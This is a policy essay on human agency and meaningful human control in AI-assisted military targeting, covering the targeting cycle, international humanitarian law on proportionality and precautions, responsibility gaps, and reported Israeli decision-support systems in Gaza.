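# Human agency in AI-assisted targeting, and how states can frame the issue internationally

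## What human agency means in a targeting decision, and where AI enters it

Targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, carrying out the attack and judging the result. Many armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for this. Software sorts drone footage and other surveillance data, proposes people or buildings as targets and ranks them, while a person formally decides whether to attack. An early example is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017 to analyse large volumes of drone video with machine learning. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* traces its growth into the Maven Smart System, an interface that combines many types of data and highlights potential targets. Frank Whitworth, as director of the US agency that runs Maven, called it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

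That can be true of the software but settle little about the decision. On paper, a person still makes the decision even if they have only four seconds, do not know how the software arrived at its proposal, or cannot stop what follows. Such a person lacks what some researchers call *human agency*, the ability to understand and foresee what a system will do in its context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act so that the decision has effect. Much of a targeting decision happens well before the moment of approval, so where that ability matters depends on how the decision comes about.

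### Four phases, and what AI does in each

Targeting doctrine differs between militaries. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condensed several published doctrines into a *targeting cycle* of four phases. First, commanders set the overall aims. Second, staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack. Third, units find and attack the target. Fourth, analysts assess what the attack achieved. In practice, phases may overlap or run at the same time, and people may return to an earlier one.

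An *AI decision support system* is software that uses AI to inform these steps and leaves the decision to a person. It may do one or more of three things: describe a situation, for instance by filtering intelligence and flagging relevant items; predict events, such as enemy troop movements; and recommend a course of action or nominate a target. *Target nomination* means proposing a person or object for attack before anyone has approved it. Computerised decision support is old, and some earlier systems ran on explicit rules. Machine learning, including large language models, has renewed the debate because it can combine many sources of data at once.

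So far, AI does little in the first phase. Blanchard and Bruun judge that software giving real support to commanders' higher aims is probably more an aspiration than a reality. Where staffs use AI in wargames, the results may influence those aims indirectly.

Nomination happens in the second phase. Given a list of suspected fighters, software can compare data on their habits (where they go, when, whom they meet) with data on other people, and mark those whose patterns correlate as potential targets. This identifies a resemblance, and someone still has to judge whether it means anything. AI can also describe a target's surroundings by mapping critical infrastructure, and some commentators expect such maps to improve predictions of collateral damage, the harm an attack does to civilians and civilian objects. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot to recommend which munition planners should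 use to destroy a target, and its training data purportedly included military doctrine and the law of war.

During the mission, AI can show where a target is. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a particular person is at a particular place. Other software compares courses of action or recommends an available, suitable weapon.

In the fourth phase, software can estimate the damage and supply material for after-action reports. The cycle then repeats, so a target that the software wrongly classes as intact may be listed again.

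Force reaches the target in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. An officer given a ranked list looks at the top first and may never learn what the software left out.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It belongs only to the mission phase. It does not have to contain AI. Some people class landmines as autonomous weapons, and the CCW expert group, the UN body where states discuss these weapons, has mostly not treated AI as essential to them.

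Autonomous weapons and decision support systems differ in the kind of human decision behind the attack. With an autonomous weapon, people specify a type of target in advance, such as an enemy radar, and the weapon applies that description to whatever its sensors find. With a decision support system, a person decides whether to attack a particular building or person.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will therefore attack the civilian unless something prevents it. The same mistake in a decision support system does no damage until someone believes it and acts on it. So safeguards for autonomous weapons have concentrated on limits that people set beforehand (target types, duration, area) and on ways to stop the weapon. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun point out that safeguards should protect the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

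The same equipment can be a decision-support system in one setting and an autonomous weapon in another. In manual mode, the American MIM-104 Patriot air-defence missile system detects and selects a target, and a human operator then decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun, who take the example from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), conclude that a system's configuration, the rules of engagement and the command over it can determine what the system is. Classifying a system requires looking at its *control architecture*, meaning the technical and organisational rules on who may authorise what, on what information and with how much automation.

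But switching to manual does not by itself give the operator a real choice. Air defence systems, which 89 states operate by SIPRI's estimate, are an example. Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, reviewed them in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) and found that automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. They have nothing useful to do for long stretches and then must act very fast, often within a couple of seconds, on the output of a system too complex for them to understand. Bode counts these conditions among the factors in several disasters, including the shooting down of Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in 2020, and two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

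### A definition in three parts

The most usable account of a real choice comes from the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit of good practices for governments, developers and military users. Bode's team produced it with 49 participants from technical, military, legal, political and civil-society backgrounds, through a survey, interviews and two workshops. The definition itself came out of the team's review of earlier literature. A person exercises human agency, on this definition, who has the capacity

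1. to "understand and reasonably foresee" what a system does, and with what effects, in the context at hand;
2. to deliberate and to settle on a suitable response while there is still time; and
3. to take action that "can impact the use of the system".

The "and" matters. Someone with two of the three capacities does not have human agency in this sense.

Researchers in the same circle have also worded the third part differently. *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, which Bode's related AutoNorms project sent to the UN in 2025, describes the person as acting "in a way where responsibility is guaranteed", and Nadibaidze used similar wording in 2024. The toolkit's wording is easier to check, because an inspector could establish in an exercise whether a person's "no" stops an attack. Other people assign responsibility, often afterwards, and they can assign it to someone who could not have changed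 anything.

An invented case shows why the definition needs all its parts. Major Lind works nights in a targeting cell. A system nominates a two-storey building as an enemy command post and scores it 91 out of 100. Lind must approve or reject the nomination. The building actually houses an ambulance dispatch office, whose radio traffic and night-time vehicle movements resemble those of a headquarters.

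Suppose that Lind has an hour to decide and her rejection would be final, but she does not understand the system. Nobody has told her that the developers trained the software on data from a rural front, where there were no ambulance offices for it to mistake for targets. She spends the hour confirming that the radios are transmitting and that vehicles come and go at night, and then she approves. Participants in the AutoPractices work warned that an output can be technically correct and still wrong for the context, as it is here.

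Suppose instead that Lind has the knowledge but not the time. She helped to test the system and knows that it misidentifies ambulance offices. Her rejection of a nomination would still be final. But a new nomination reaches her every twenty seconds, and looking up what a building is for takes five minutes, so she cannot make the check she knows is needed. Time pressure also strengthens automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, so she may stop wanting to check.

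Finally, suppose Lind has both the knowledge and the time. She looks up the building, finds the ambulance service and correctly rejects the nomination. Her rejection has no effect and the strike goes ahead, because the staff who assign weapons draw their targets from the same database and treat every nomination as valid unless a general removes it.

In the versions where Lind approved, the file contains her name, her rank and the time, just as it would after a sound decision. This is *nominal approval*, a sign-off from someone who lacks the time, information or authority to reach a different decision. The file would soon look the same in the last version too, once Lind noticed that her rejections changed nothing and stopped making them. Each version needs a different remedy. More time would not have helped when Lind knew nothing about the training data, more training would not have helped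 when she had twenty seconds, and neither would have helped when her rejection had no effect.

### From control to agency

For most of its history, the weapons debate used the term *human control* rather than "human agency". Human control is a person's power to direct, limit or stop a system's use of force, and campaigners and diplomats usually added the word "meaningful". Wood (2026), a philosopher's defence of some autonomous weapons, credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who used it in 2013 to press the British government for regulation. People came to describe control by a person's position relative to a "loop". Someone *in* the loop must authorise each use of force. Someone *on* the loop supervises and may have a short time to veto. When humans are *off* the loop, the system finds and attacks targets without them.

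Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues for speaking of human agency rather than human control. Discussion of control developed around the last stage of targeting, the release of force. It directs attention to whether a person is present at that stage, even if only for show, and away from earlier work such as preparing data. "Control" also suggests that influence runs only from the human to the machine, whereas people who work with decision support share part of their thinking with the software, and what it shows them affects what they think next. A 2025 preprint by Nadibaidze, Bode and Blanchard, whose title begins *From Human Control to Human Agency*, makes the same change of term. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, by Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025), applies the idea of agency across a system's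 *life cycle*, from the decision to develop it to its review and retirement.

The new term came with the idea of *distributed agency*. Bode draws on science and technology studies, a field that examines how people and technologies influence one another, and locates agency in the interaction between people and machines. Bode disagrees with American and British military documents, which tend to treat humans and machines as separate things with complementary strengths, with the human in charge and the machine as a tool. Each way for people and machines to work together falls somewhere on a spectrum, with more room for human judgement at one end and more weight on machine output at the other. A military could place its own practices on that spectrum and watch which way they drift. A drift towards machine output might matter little in data processing but a great deal in target nomination. No one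 deals with just one system, and AutoNorms warned that people who work with a network of systems may act on some of the outputs and still exercise little agency overall.

Major Lind's troubles fit this description. In each version, someone else had already caused them: the developers who chose the training data, the commander who set the pace, or whoever gave the weapons staff direct access to the database. The AutoPractices definition covers these people too, because the project meant it for groups across the life cycle, not only for users. Some participants said the wording seemed to be about the moment of use, though most of their own answers concerned the early stages.

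Distributed agency holds that many people share in a targeting decision and that machines hold a share of agency too. The first claim is hard to dispute, but Wood denies the second, arguing that AI systems are not agents and that they execute processes rather than make decisions. Wood gives the example of a smart thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the office temperature to suit. When the owner puts on a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition risks falling ill. The owner forgot something, but controlled the thermostat throughout. Wood argues by the same reasoning that people can have meaningful control over a weapon they cannot recall, provided that they have set its limits and target parameters beforehand. Such a weapon extends its user's will, but Wood's argument does not defend using a system to form that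 will in the user's place.

Bode partly concedes the point about machines by also rejecting the idea of a machine agency separate from the people who design the software and label its data. Calling the software an agent rather than a filter makes little practical difference anyway. If it drops half the relevant reports before Lind sees them, her choice narrows by the same amount either way. Wood's argument also seems to apply less to decision support than to weapons. Someone who sets a thermostat, or a target profile, already knows what they want done, whereas a nomination system is attractive because it proposes targets nobody had thought of yet.

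*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) takes this further by examining software agents built on large language models, which armies are considering for intelligence analysis and battle management. It argues that some of these agents take over initiative and interpretation by determining what to look into and what the findings mean, and that this makes them unfit for any role in lethal targeting. It accepts that other agents of this kind may be compatible with human control.

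A more awkward objection for anyone drafting a text is that "agency" is vaguer than "control", and a state might find it easier to satisfy. The term is indeed vague. *Who acts?* (2026), a paper for a British international studies conference, describes agency as under-theorised in the debate on military AI. Bode admits that the concept is open to many readings, and has used several. In the January 2025 brief, agency is "the capacity to decide and act"; in a statement of June 2026, it is an "intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". Neither definition includes foresight or time, two of the things Lind lacked.

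Agency may be an easier standard to satisfy than control. Control concerns a relation between a person and a weapon, and an operator either can stop the weapon or cannot. Agency is a capacity, which people can have without ever using, so a government could point to well-trained officers with a reject button and claim to have met the standard. If agency is spread over forty people, each of them can also say that it lay with the others. A change of vocabulary can loosen a standard. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", partly because requiring direct oversight reduces the benefits that militaries seek from autonomy.

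Bode (2026) answered this at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June, describing agency as a dimension of human judgement and control and a condition for them, not a replacement for them. Control is nominal when people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. A state that accepts this has to show both that a person holds the controls and that the person is in a position to use them. The older term, "meaningful human control", has also been criticised as vague. Wood recalls that five years after Moyes introduced it, scholars still complained that policymakers had no detailed theory of what it meant. The CCW expert group has since moved on to "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

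The answer holds for the three-part definition but not for the term "human agency" on its own. A text that promises only "human agency" leaves a government more room than one that promises control over each attack, and a text that requires control and also spells out foresight, time and effect leaves the least. The case for the term comes largely from one circle of researchers (Bode leads both AutoNorms and AutoPractices, and Nadibaidze and Blanchard belong to the AutoPractices team), and states have been slower to adopt it. The expert group's guiding principles of 2019 refer to "human-machine interaction", and the call to action from the 2023 REAIM summit on military AI refers to "human oversight".

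A government that wants to change that language can try three main forums. The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW expert group) meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. Decision support systems are not a formal topic there. The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, decides by vote. Its debate on military AI beyond autonomous weapons follows from a General Assembly resolution of December 2024. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, bring governments together with industry, researchers and civil society and produce voluntary documents.

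## Which judgements the law of war leaves to people

Binding law already covers the decision to attack. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Most of its treaty rules on targeting are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, adopted in 1977 and usually called Additional Protocol I. As of June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the Wikipedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, has its own rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the US military's manual contains versions of all three.

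None of these rules mentions AI, and they are addressed to people. Article 57, for example, places its main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander may use a machine to establish facts, but the law also requires some judgements that facts alone cannot settle.

### Three rules, and what a machine can contribute to each

The rule of *distinction*, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under Article 52, a building or other object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers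 a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Software can help establish whether there is a transmitter on the roof, who went in this morning, or whether the mark on the wall is a red cross. It takes an evaluation to decide whether the transmitter's contribution is "effective", or whether a man who drives food to fighters is taking a direct part in hostilities. Someone also has to decide how much doubt is too much. In case of doubt, Article 52 presumes that a house or school is not being used for military purposes. It sets no percentage at which doubt ends, so a score of 91 out of 100, like the one Major Lind saw, cannot by itself overcome the presumption.

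*Proportionality*, in Articles 51 and 57, applies once the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians (deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination) would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A machine can help predict the harm, for example by modelling a blast or estimating how many people live on a floor. It can also help assess part of the advantage, such as how many enemy units depend on a bridge. But the treaty does not define "excessive", and lives and military advantage have no common unit.

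Lawyers judge whether an attack was proportionate by asking what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. The outcome alone therefore neither proves a breach nor excuses a reckless decision. The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022), which outlines a possible manual for the CCW expert group, describes the proportionality rule as requiring a "qualitative, subjective and strategic appreciation" of the advantage and the expected impact.

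*Precautions in attack*, under Article 57, begin with a duty of constant care to spare civilians. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" usually means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

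The questions of fact here include whether a drone can reach the building by noon and which smaller bomb is in stock. Deciding whether the extra certainty justifies an hour's delay, or how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians, requires an evaluation. According to the British outline, autonomous systems may help carry out the duty, but "the obligation cannot be divested onto the system".

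In practice, facts and evaluations are mixed. "Civilian" is a legal category, so a tool that reports a civilian count has already applied somebody's definition of the term.

### A building with an estimate attached

In a hypothetical case, Colonel Rehn wants to destroy an enemy radio relay, assumed to be a military objective, on the top floor of an apartment building. It is ten in the morning. Using mobile phone data that is six hours old, a planning tool estimates that there are 4 civilians in the building, with a range of 0 to 25.

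Rehn needs to know what the 4 means. If it is an average, two different situations could produce it. The ground floor might house a clinic that opens on some mornings, with a four-in-five chance that the building is empty and a one-in-five chance that 20 people are inside. The average is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20 = 4, although there will never be four people there. Or a family of four might live upstairs and nearly always be at home, with relatives occasionally visiting, which also gives an average of about 4.

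The screen looks the same in both cases, but the sensible precautions differ. If there is a clinic, somebody can watch the door, and Rehn will learn whether twenty people are inside or none. If there is a family, watching the door adds little, but a warning or a smaller weapon might save them.

The range might cover 95 per cent of the outcomes the model allows for, or only half of them, and it reflects only the kinds of error the developers thought to include. Phone data from four in the morning shows who sleeps in the building. By ten the residents may have left and the patients arrived, and a range calculated from the night's data may not account for them. Small children carry no phones, so they are not counted in the data. If the software treats every adult man near the relay as a fighter, the estimate of 4 depends on a legal conclusion that Rehn has never reviewed.

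Rehn also needs an estimate of the harm the particular weapon would cause, since a person in the building won't necessarily be hurt. The estimate has to cover deaths, injuries and damage, including damage to the clinic's equipment or a water main under the street.

Article 57 then requires Rehn to ask what it would take to learn more. If a drone could get there in twenty minutes and the relay will still be there, an attack based on six-hour-old data is hard to defend, whatever the number. If the relay is directing fire at Rehn's own troops, people may die during a twenty-minute wait, so less checking is feasible.

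Even if Rehn knew that exactly four civilians would die, that would not settle whether the deaths were excessive. A reasonable commander might go ahead if the relay is coordinating an assault due within the hour and nothing else would interrupt it, but the same four deaths look excessive if the enemy can replace the relay by evening. The tool's estimate includes none of this information. A developer could add a score for military advantage and a permitted ratio of deaths to points, but then whoever chose the ratio would have made the evaluation, perhaps months earlier and without knowing anything about this building.

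The US military has used a threshold somewhat like such a ratio, called the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this number, the commander needed a superior's approval. Reported values ranged from zero to thirty. Its designers did not intend it as a measure of what was lawful. The Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018.

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) treats the cut-off as part of a longer trend in which militaries turn legal and ethical judgements into thresholds and statistical models. Dorsey, a scholar of international law, accepts that AI tools can help protect civilians, but warns that their speed and scale could entrench this trend. *Anchoring*, the tendency to adjust too little from the first number one sees, is one way this could happen. A commander with a cut-off of ten and an estimate of four may feel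 there are six to spare, and stop looking for a way to reduce the harm to zero. Yet Article 57 requires planners to minimise civilian harm even when it would not be excessive.

That is a reason to be wary of treating a number as permission to strike. Estimates are still worth making, because investigators can compare an estimate of four deaths with the eleven people who died. They can do much less with a rating of "low risk".

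Some international lawyers distinguish software that supplies information from software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate, and regard the second kind as unfit for purpose. Machine learning assesses a new case by its resemblance to cases in the training data, but a commander has to judge the particular attack, including anything unusual about it. To train such a tool, developers would also need a large set of past attacks labelled "excessive" or "not excessive", and reasonable commanders would disagree about many of the labels. Software that only supplies information avoids this labelling problem, but it still selects which information the commander considers.

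### How far a person may rely on the output

States in this debate do not generally claim that commanders must manage without automated help. Counter-battery radar, which traces incoming shells back to the gun, has long shown artillery crews where to fire. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a paper for the CCW expert group, gives it as an example of a permissible aid and then offers an unusually concrete test. Whether a person may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective depends, among other things, on

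- how well people understand the machine's record of not mistaking civilian objects for military ones;
- whether the operator gives the assessment appropriate weight relative to other evidence; and
- how urgent the decision is.

The paper describes two cases. In the first, relying on the system seems reasonable because it has a very low rate of false positives, perhaps lower than a person's, intelligence reports support its assessment, and the setting is combat. In the second, false positives are common, there is no hurry, and the context contradicts the system's assessment, so an immediate strike seems unreasonable and the person should look for more information.

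Both cases are easy because all the factors in each support the same conclusion. Someone like Rehn is more likely to face conflicting factors, such as a good system, a file with little information and a superior who wants an answer. The paper does not rank these factors.

The phrase "rate of false positives" can also mislead. Suppose that software screens 100,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. It correctly flags 90 of those, and it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 civilian buildings, or 999. Only 90 of its 1,089 nominations are therefore correct, about one in twelve. The person approving them needs to know what share of *nominations* are wrong, and that share changes with the area searched, even if the software stays the same. An officer who has heard only "one per cent" does not understand the machine's accuracy in the way the American test requires.

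The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict, takes a firmer position. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. They may use decision-support systems, but they must not base a legal assessment solely on the output, and they need to cross-check it against all other reasonably available intelligence. The ICRC worries that a person could become "a human rubber stamp" by launching an attack based on the output alone.

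These positions are closer than they look. The United States also describes a machine's assessment as one source among several. Urgency counts in the American test, and the ICRC's wording also allows for it, because less information will be "reasonably available" under fire. The positions differ when there is no second source and no time to find one. The ICRC's wording then rules out relying on the machine alone, while the American factors leave room to argue that a very accurate system and a pressing threat justify doing so. Counter-battery fire can come close to this situation, since the radar track may be the best evidence of where the gun is. A state that adopts the ICRC's wording should decide beforehand what counts as another source, because agreement between two programs confirms very little if both draw on the same phone data.

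The ICRC offers its position as a preliminary recommendation, not as settled law. Blanchard and Bruun find broad acceptance both that the law allows people to rely on automated technology when making these assessments and that this reliance has a limit. They leave open whether relying on probabilistic targeting advice erodes duties that depend on the context of each attack. The debate on autonomous weapons offers little help with this question. It has mainly been about whether an assessment made before activation stays valid once the weapon is operating on its own, while the concern with decision support is whether the person made an assessment at all.

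### The case that AI improves compliance

People also misjudge who is in a building, especially when they are tired or under attack, so any fair assessment of the software has to compare it with real people rather than an ideal commander. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) argues that weapons that do what commanders intend help them carry out lawful intentions and minimise harm to civilians. The United States added in 2019 that automation could make human decisions more accurate in stressful, time-critical situations, and that software updates can make a system better at avoiding civilian casualties.

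The ICRC accepts much of this, despite its serious concerns about these tools. It sees possible gains from software that tracks where civilians are and alerts forces to their presence, recognises protective emblems, or helps planners choose a weapon that does less incidental harm. In cities, AI could gather and summarise public information about who and what is in an area. Some armed forces already use computerised estimates of civilian casualties as one input to the proportionality assessment.

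There is also a legal argument for using such tools. Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target. If Rehn's headquarters has a reliable tool that would reveal the clinic, using it is feasible, and a commander who leaves it switched off may be in breach. The United States similarly argues that a reliable function that guides a missile to the intended target could count as a feasible precaution. A system that picks out enemy forces entering an area might discriminate better than a minefield or artillery fire, and the paper suggests that using it might then be a precaution forces *should* take.

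This argument seems right within its limits, and a government that wants restrictions should acknowledge this. A blanket ban on AI in target verification could leave some civilians worse off.

The duty to verify targets and reduce harm supports software that looks for protected sites such as clinics, but not software that mainly lengthens the list of targets. Much also depends on how a headquarters uses the time it saves. If a tool cuts an hour's analysis to a minute, the staff could spend the other fifty-nine minutes checking the result, or they could use the hour to approve sixty targets. If they approve sixty, only the software scrutinises each building, and one flaw can affect the whole list. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, find the claims for improved compliance reasonable on the surface, assuming the systems are soundly engineered, but argue that reports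 from Gaza contradict that assumption.

Reliability in one place is also weak evidence of reliability in another. The ICRC points out that training data can lose its value quickly once fighting starts, because the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour. A tool that counted as a precaution may therefore become a hazard within two months.

Some lawyers think it makes no sense to ask whether machines "comply better" than people, because compliance partly consists in a person reasoning well about the attack, and an algorithm's output is not such reasoning. The summary of the expert group's 2019 discussions, CCW GGE (2019), records that many delegations held that only humans can comply with this law. This is a good objection to letting software decide what civilian harm is excessive. It is much weaker against software that counts people, since the rules exist to spare civilians, and a miscount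 endangers them even when a human makes it.

### Whether decision support needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon plainly needs such a review, but it is less clear whether a laptop program that ranks buildings does.

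The ICRC reads the article broadly, treating software that forms part of a weapon as a "means" of warfare and software that influences how forces use weapons as a "method", so states must review a decision support system if it is part of how they expect to use a weapon. The ICRC also asks states to review other AI involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as a matter of policy. Blanchard and Bruun regard the question of what states must review as unsettled, particularly for components such as a single piece of critical software, and note that states have not addressed it systematically.

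The ICRC's reading makes sense for target nomination. If an army starts attacking people because their phone records resemble those of known fighters, it has changed how it fights, even if it uses the same bombs. The reading is harder to apply to software used further from the attack. An army may put someone on a target list because of a sentence that a translation program produced, but few states would call the program a method of warfare.

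States outside the treaty can also argue that they are not obliged to conduct legal reviews. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) calls legal review a "best practice". Assaad and Dorsey reply that the duty arguably reflects customary law and so binds non-parties too.

Even a state that accepts the duty must decide what to review and when. Assaad and Dorsey identify three difficulties. Militaries may adopt civilian software for a purpose far from its original one. A machine-learning model may change after deployment, so a single review beforehand is not enough. Users may also find new uses for a tool, as Project Maven's operators did when their experiments led them to use it for targeting. The ICRC recommends that states update the review whenever they use a system in a new way or modify it in a way that changes its function or effects. The United States' *Agenda item 5(e)*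 (2020), a statement to the expert group, likewise recommends review when a weapon system is modified. The United Kingdom's outline leaves open whether machine learning makes a new review necessary.

A favourable review also does not guarantee that forces will use a system properly. Assaad and Dorsey think that the target-generating systems Israel reportedly used in Gaza could in principle have met the formal criteria of Article 36, and that the problem was more how forces used them. A reviewer who examines only the software will miss this. The ICRC therefore wants reviews to consider users' likely behaviour, including automation bias. If the army plans for Major Lind's system to make one nomination every twenty seconds, that would mean reviewing it at that pace.

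### Who answers for the attack

States agree that responsibility stays with humans and that nobody can transfer it to a machine, but it can be much harder to identify which person is responsible.

Suppose the strike on Rehn's building kills nineteen patients. A contractor chose phone data as the basis for the estimate, and an engineer decided to display an average. A staff officer approved the tool for daytime use after testing it at night, and someone else decided that six-hour-old data was fresh enough. Rehn read the screen and gave the order. Blanchard and Bruun discuss this as the *many hands* problem, in which many people's decisions across a system's life contribute to an outcome. They pair it with the *black box* problem, the difficulty of explaining why a complex system produced a given output. Decision support can worsen both because it enters the targeting cycle early and in several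 places. By the time of the attack, its outputs may have passed through several reports and lost any sign of their origin.

Armies have long divided these duties among many people. The United States points out that they fulfil them through a chain of command, in which not every individual performs every duty. For example, one officer decides whether a precaution is feasible and another unit delivers the warning. An investigator can trace responsibility through the named posts and orders in a chain of command, but the engineer who chose the average was never part of that chain and may have left the company years before.

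A state's responsibility is broader than an individual's criminal liability. Under Article 91, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, so it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a supplier. An unlawful attack falls into Article 85's gravest category only if the person committed it wilfully and, where the charge is excessive harm, knew that the harm would be excessive. If Rehn honestly believed the figure of 4, that charge would probably fail. The contractor and the engineer did not launch an attack. The state may therefore owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no individual has committed a crime.

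In 2019, delegations in the CCW GGE disagreed on whether autonomy in weapons could lead to this kind of accountability gap. The gap is easier to overlook with decision support because a person always signs the decision. If Rehn had no way to learn about the clinic, punishing Rehn would give the appearance of accountability, but the next commander would still see the same information on the screen.

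Better records would help establish which of the many people involved was responsible for what. The United States suggests that systems could automatically log their own operation and flag unusual uses for investigation, much as banks flag suspicious payments. Such a log could show that Rehn saw a 4, how old the data was, and that the order followed eleven seconds later. It would also need to cover who set the defaults and who approved the tool for which purpose, and it would still not explain why the model produced a 4.

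## What is known of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran and other wars

Neither Israel nor the United States has published logs of that kind from its recent wars. Outsiders rely on official statements, officers and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and investigators working with satellite images and missile fragments. In its statements a military usually describes its rules, while an anonymous officer recalls what people did on a particular shift, so the two accounts can differ and both be accurate.

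### Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledge that two of the disputed Israeli systems exist: Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", which deals with buildings and other objects, and Lavender, which deals with people. In a statement published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Habsora as a tool that merges separate sets of data and suggests objects for an intelligence analyst to examine. The army first used it in an operation in 2021. The IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Another system, Fire Factory, was first used in combat in Gaza in 2021, according to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a research institute in Barcelona. It analysed large amounts of data so that staff could plan air strikes quickly.

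Two Israeli sister publications, +972 and Local Call, gave a much harsher account. According to The Conversation, they reported in late 2023 that Habsora generated targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Their April 2024 investigation of Lavender (Abraham, 2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Common Dreams reported that all six had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) reported the investigation's figures but cautioned that nobody had verified them.

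| | Officers who spoke to +972 | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A list of suspected fighters, with as many as 37,000 names | A database, and an entry in it is not enough to make someone a target |
| Accuracy | About 90 per cent | Staff regularly update and verify the data; no error rate given |
| Human review | About 20 seconds per name, to confirm that the target is male | An analyst identifies the target, an intelligence officer approves it and a commander decides whether to strike |
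| "Where's Daddy?" | Alerts the army when a flagged person returns home, often to a family | No mention of the system |

The IDF calls it "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously. But this does not answer the main charge from Abraham's sources, who said that people approved the targets but that their approval meant little. The two sides do contradict each other on whether anyone had to examine the evidence behind a name. The IDF says its procedures always require this. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence.

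A written procedure does not prove what officers did in the first weeks of the war, and accounts from six officers cannot establish what was normal across a whole army. The twenty-second figure comes from one officer's description of a personal routine, excerpted in Longreads (2024). The same officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine.

If the figures are roughly right, though, such a review could do little. At twenty seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight-hour days could finish in three days. At half an hour each, they would need more than seven months. Confirming that a target is male would also catch only the women flagged by mistake, and none of the men.

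Abraham reports that the accuracy figure came from a manual check of a random sample of several hundred names, after which the army authorised wide use of the system. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 errors on a list of 37,000 people. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone could put the number anywhere between about 2,400 and 5,000. These are not estimates of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The check also tested only whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which is a looser test than whether the law permits an attack on that person. The rate of *unlawful* nominations could therefore have been higher than 10 per cent even if the check was sound.

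Later work from outside the army has mostly supported the critics without settling the dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The tools were Habsora, Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and one that tracks mobile phones to monitor whether people have left an area. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found no sign of a process for correcting the model once it was in operational use. Such a process may exist out of public view. If it doesn't, officers who found mistakes had no way to improve the next list.

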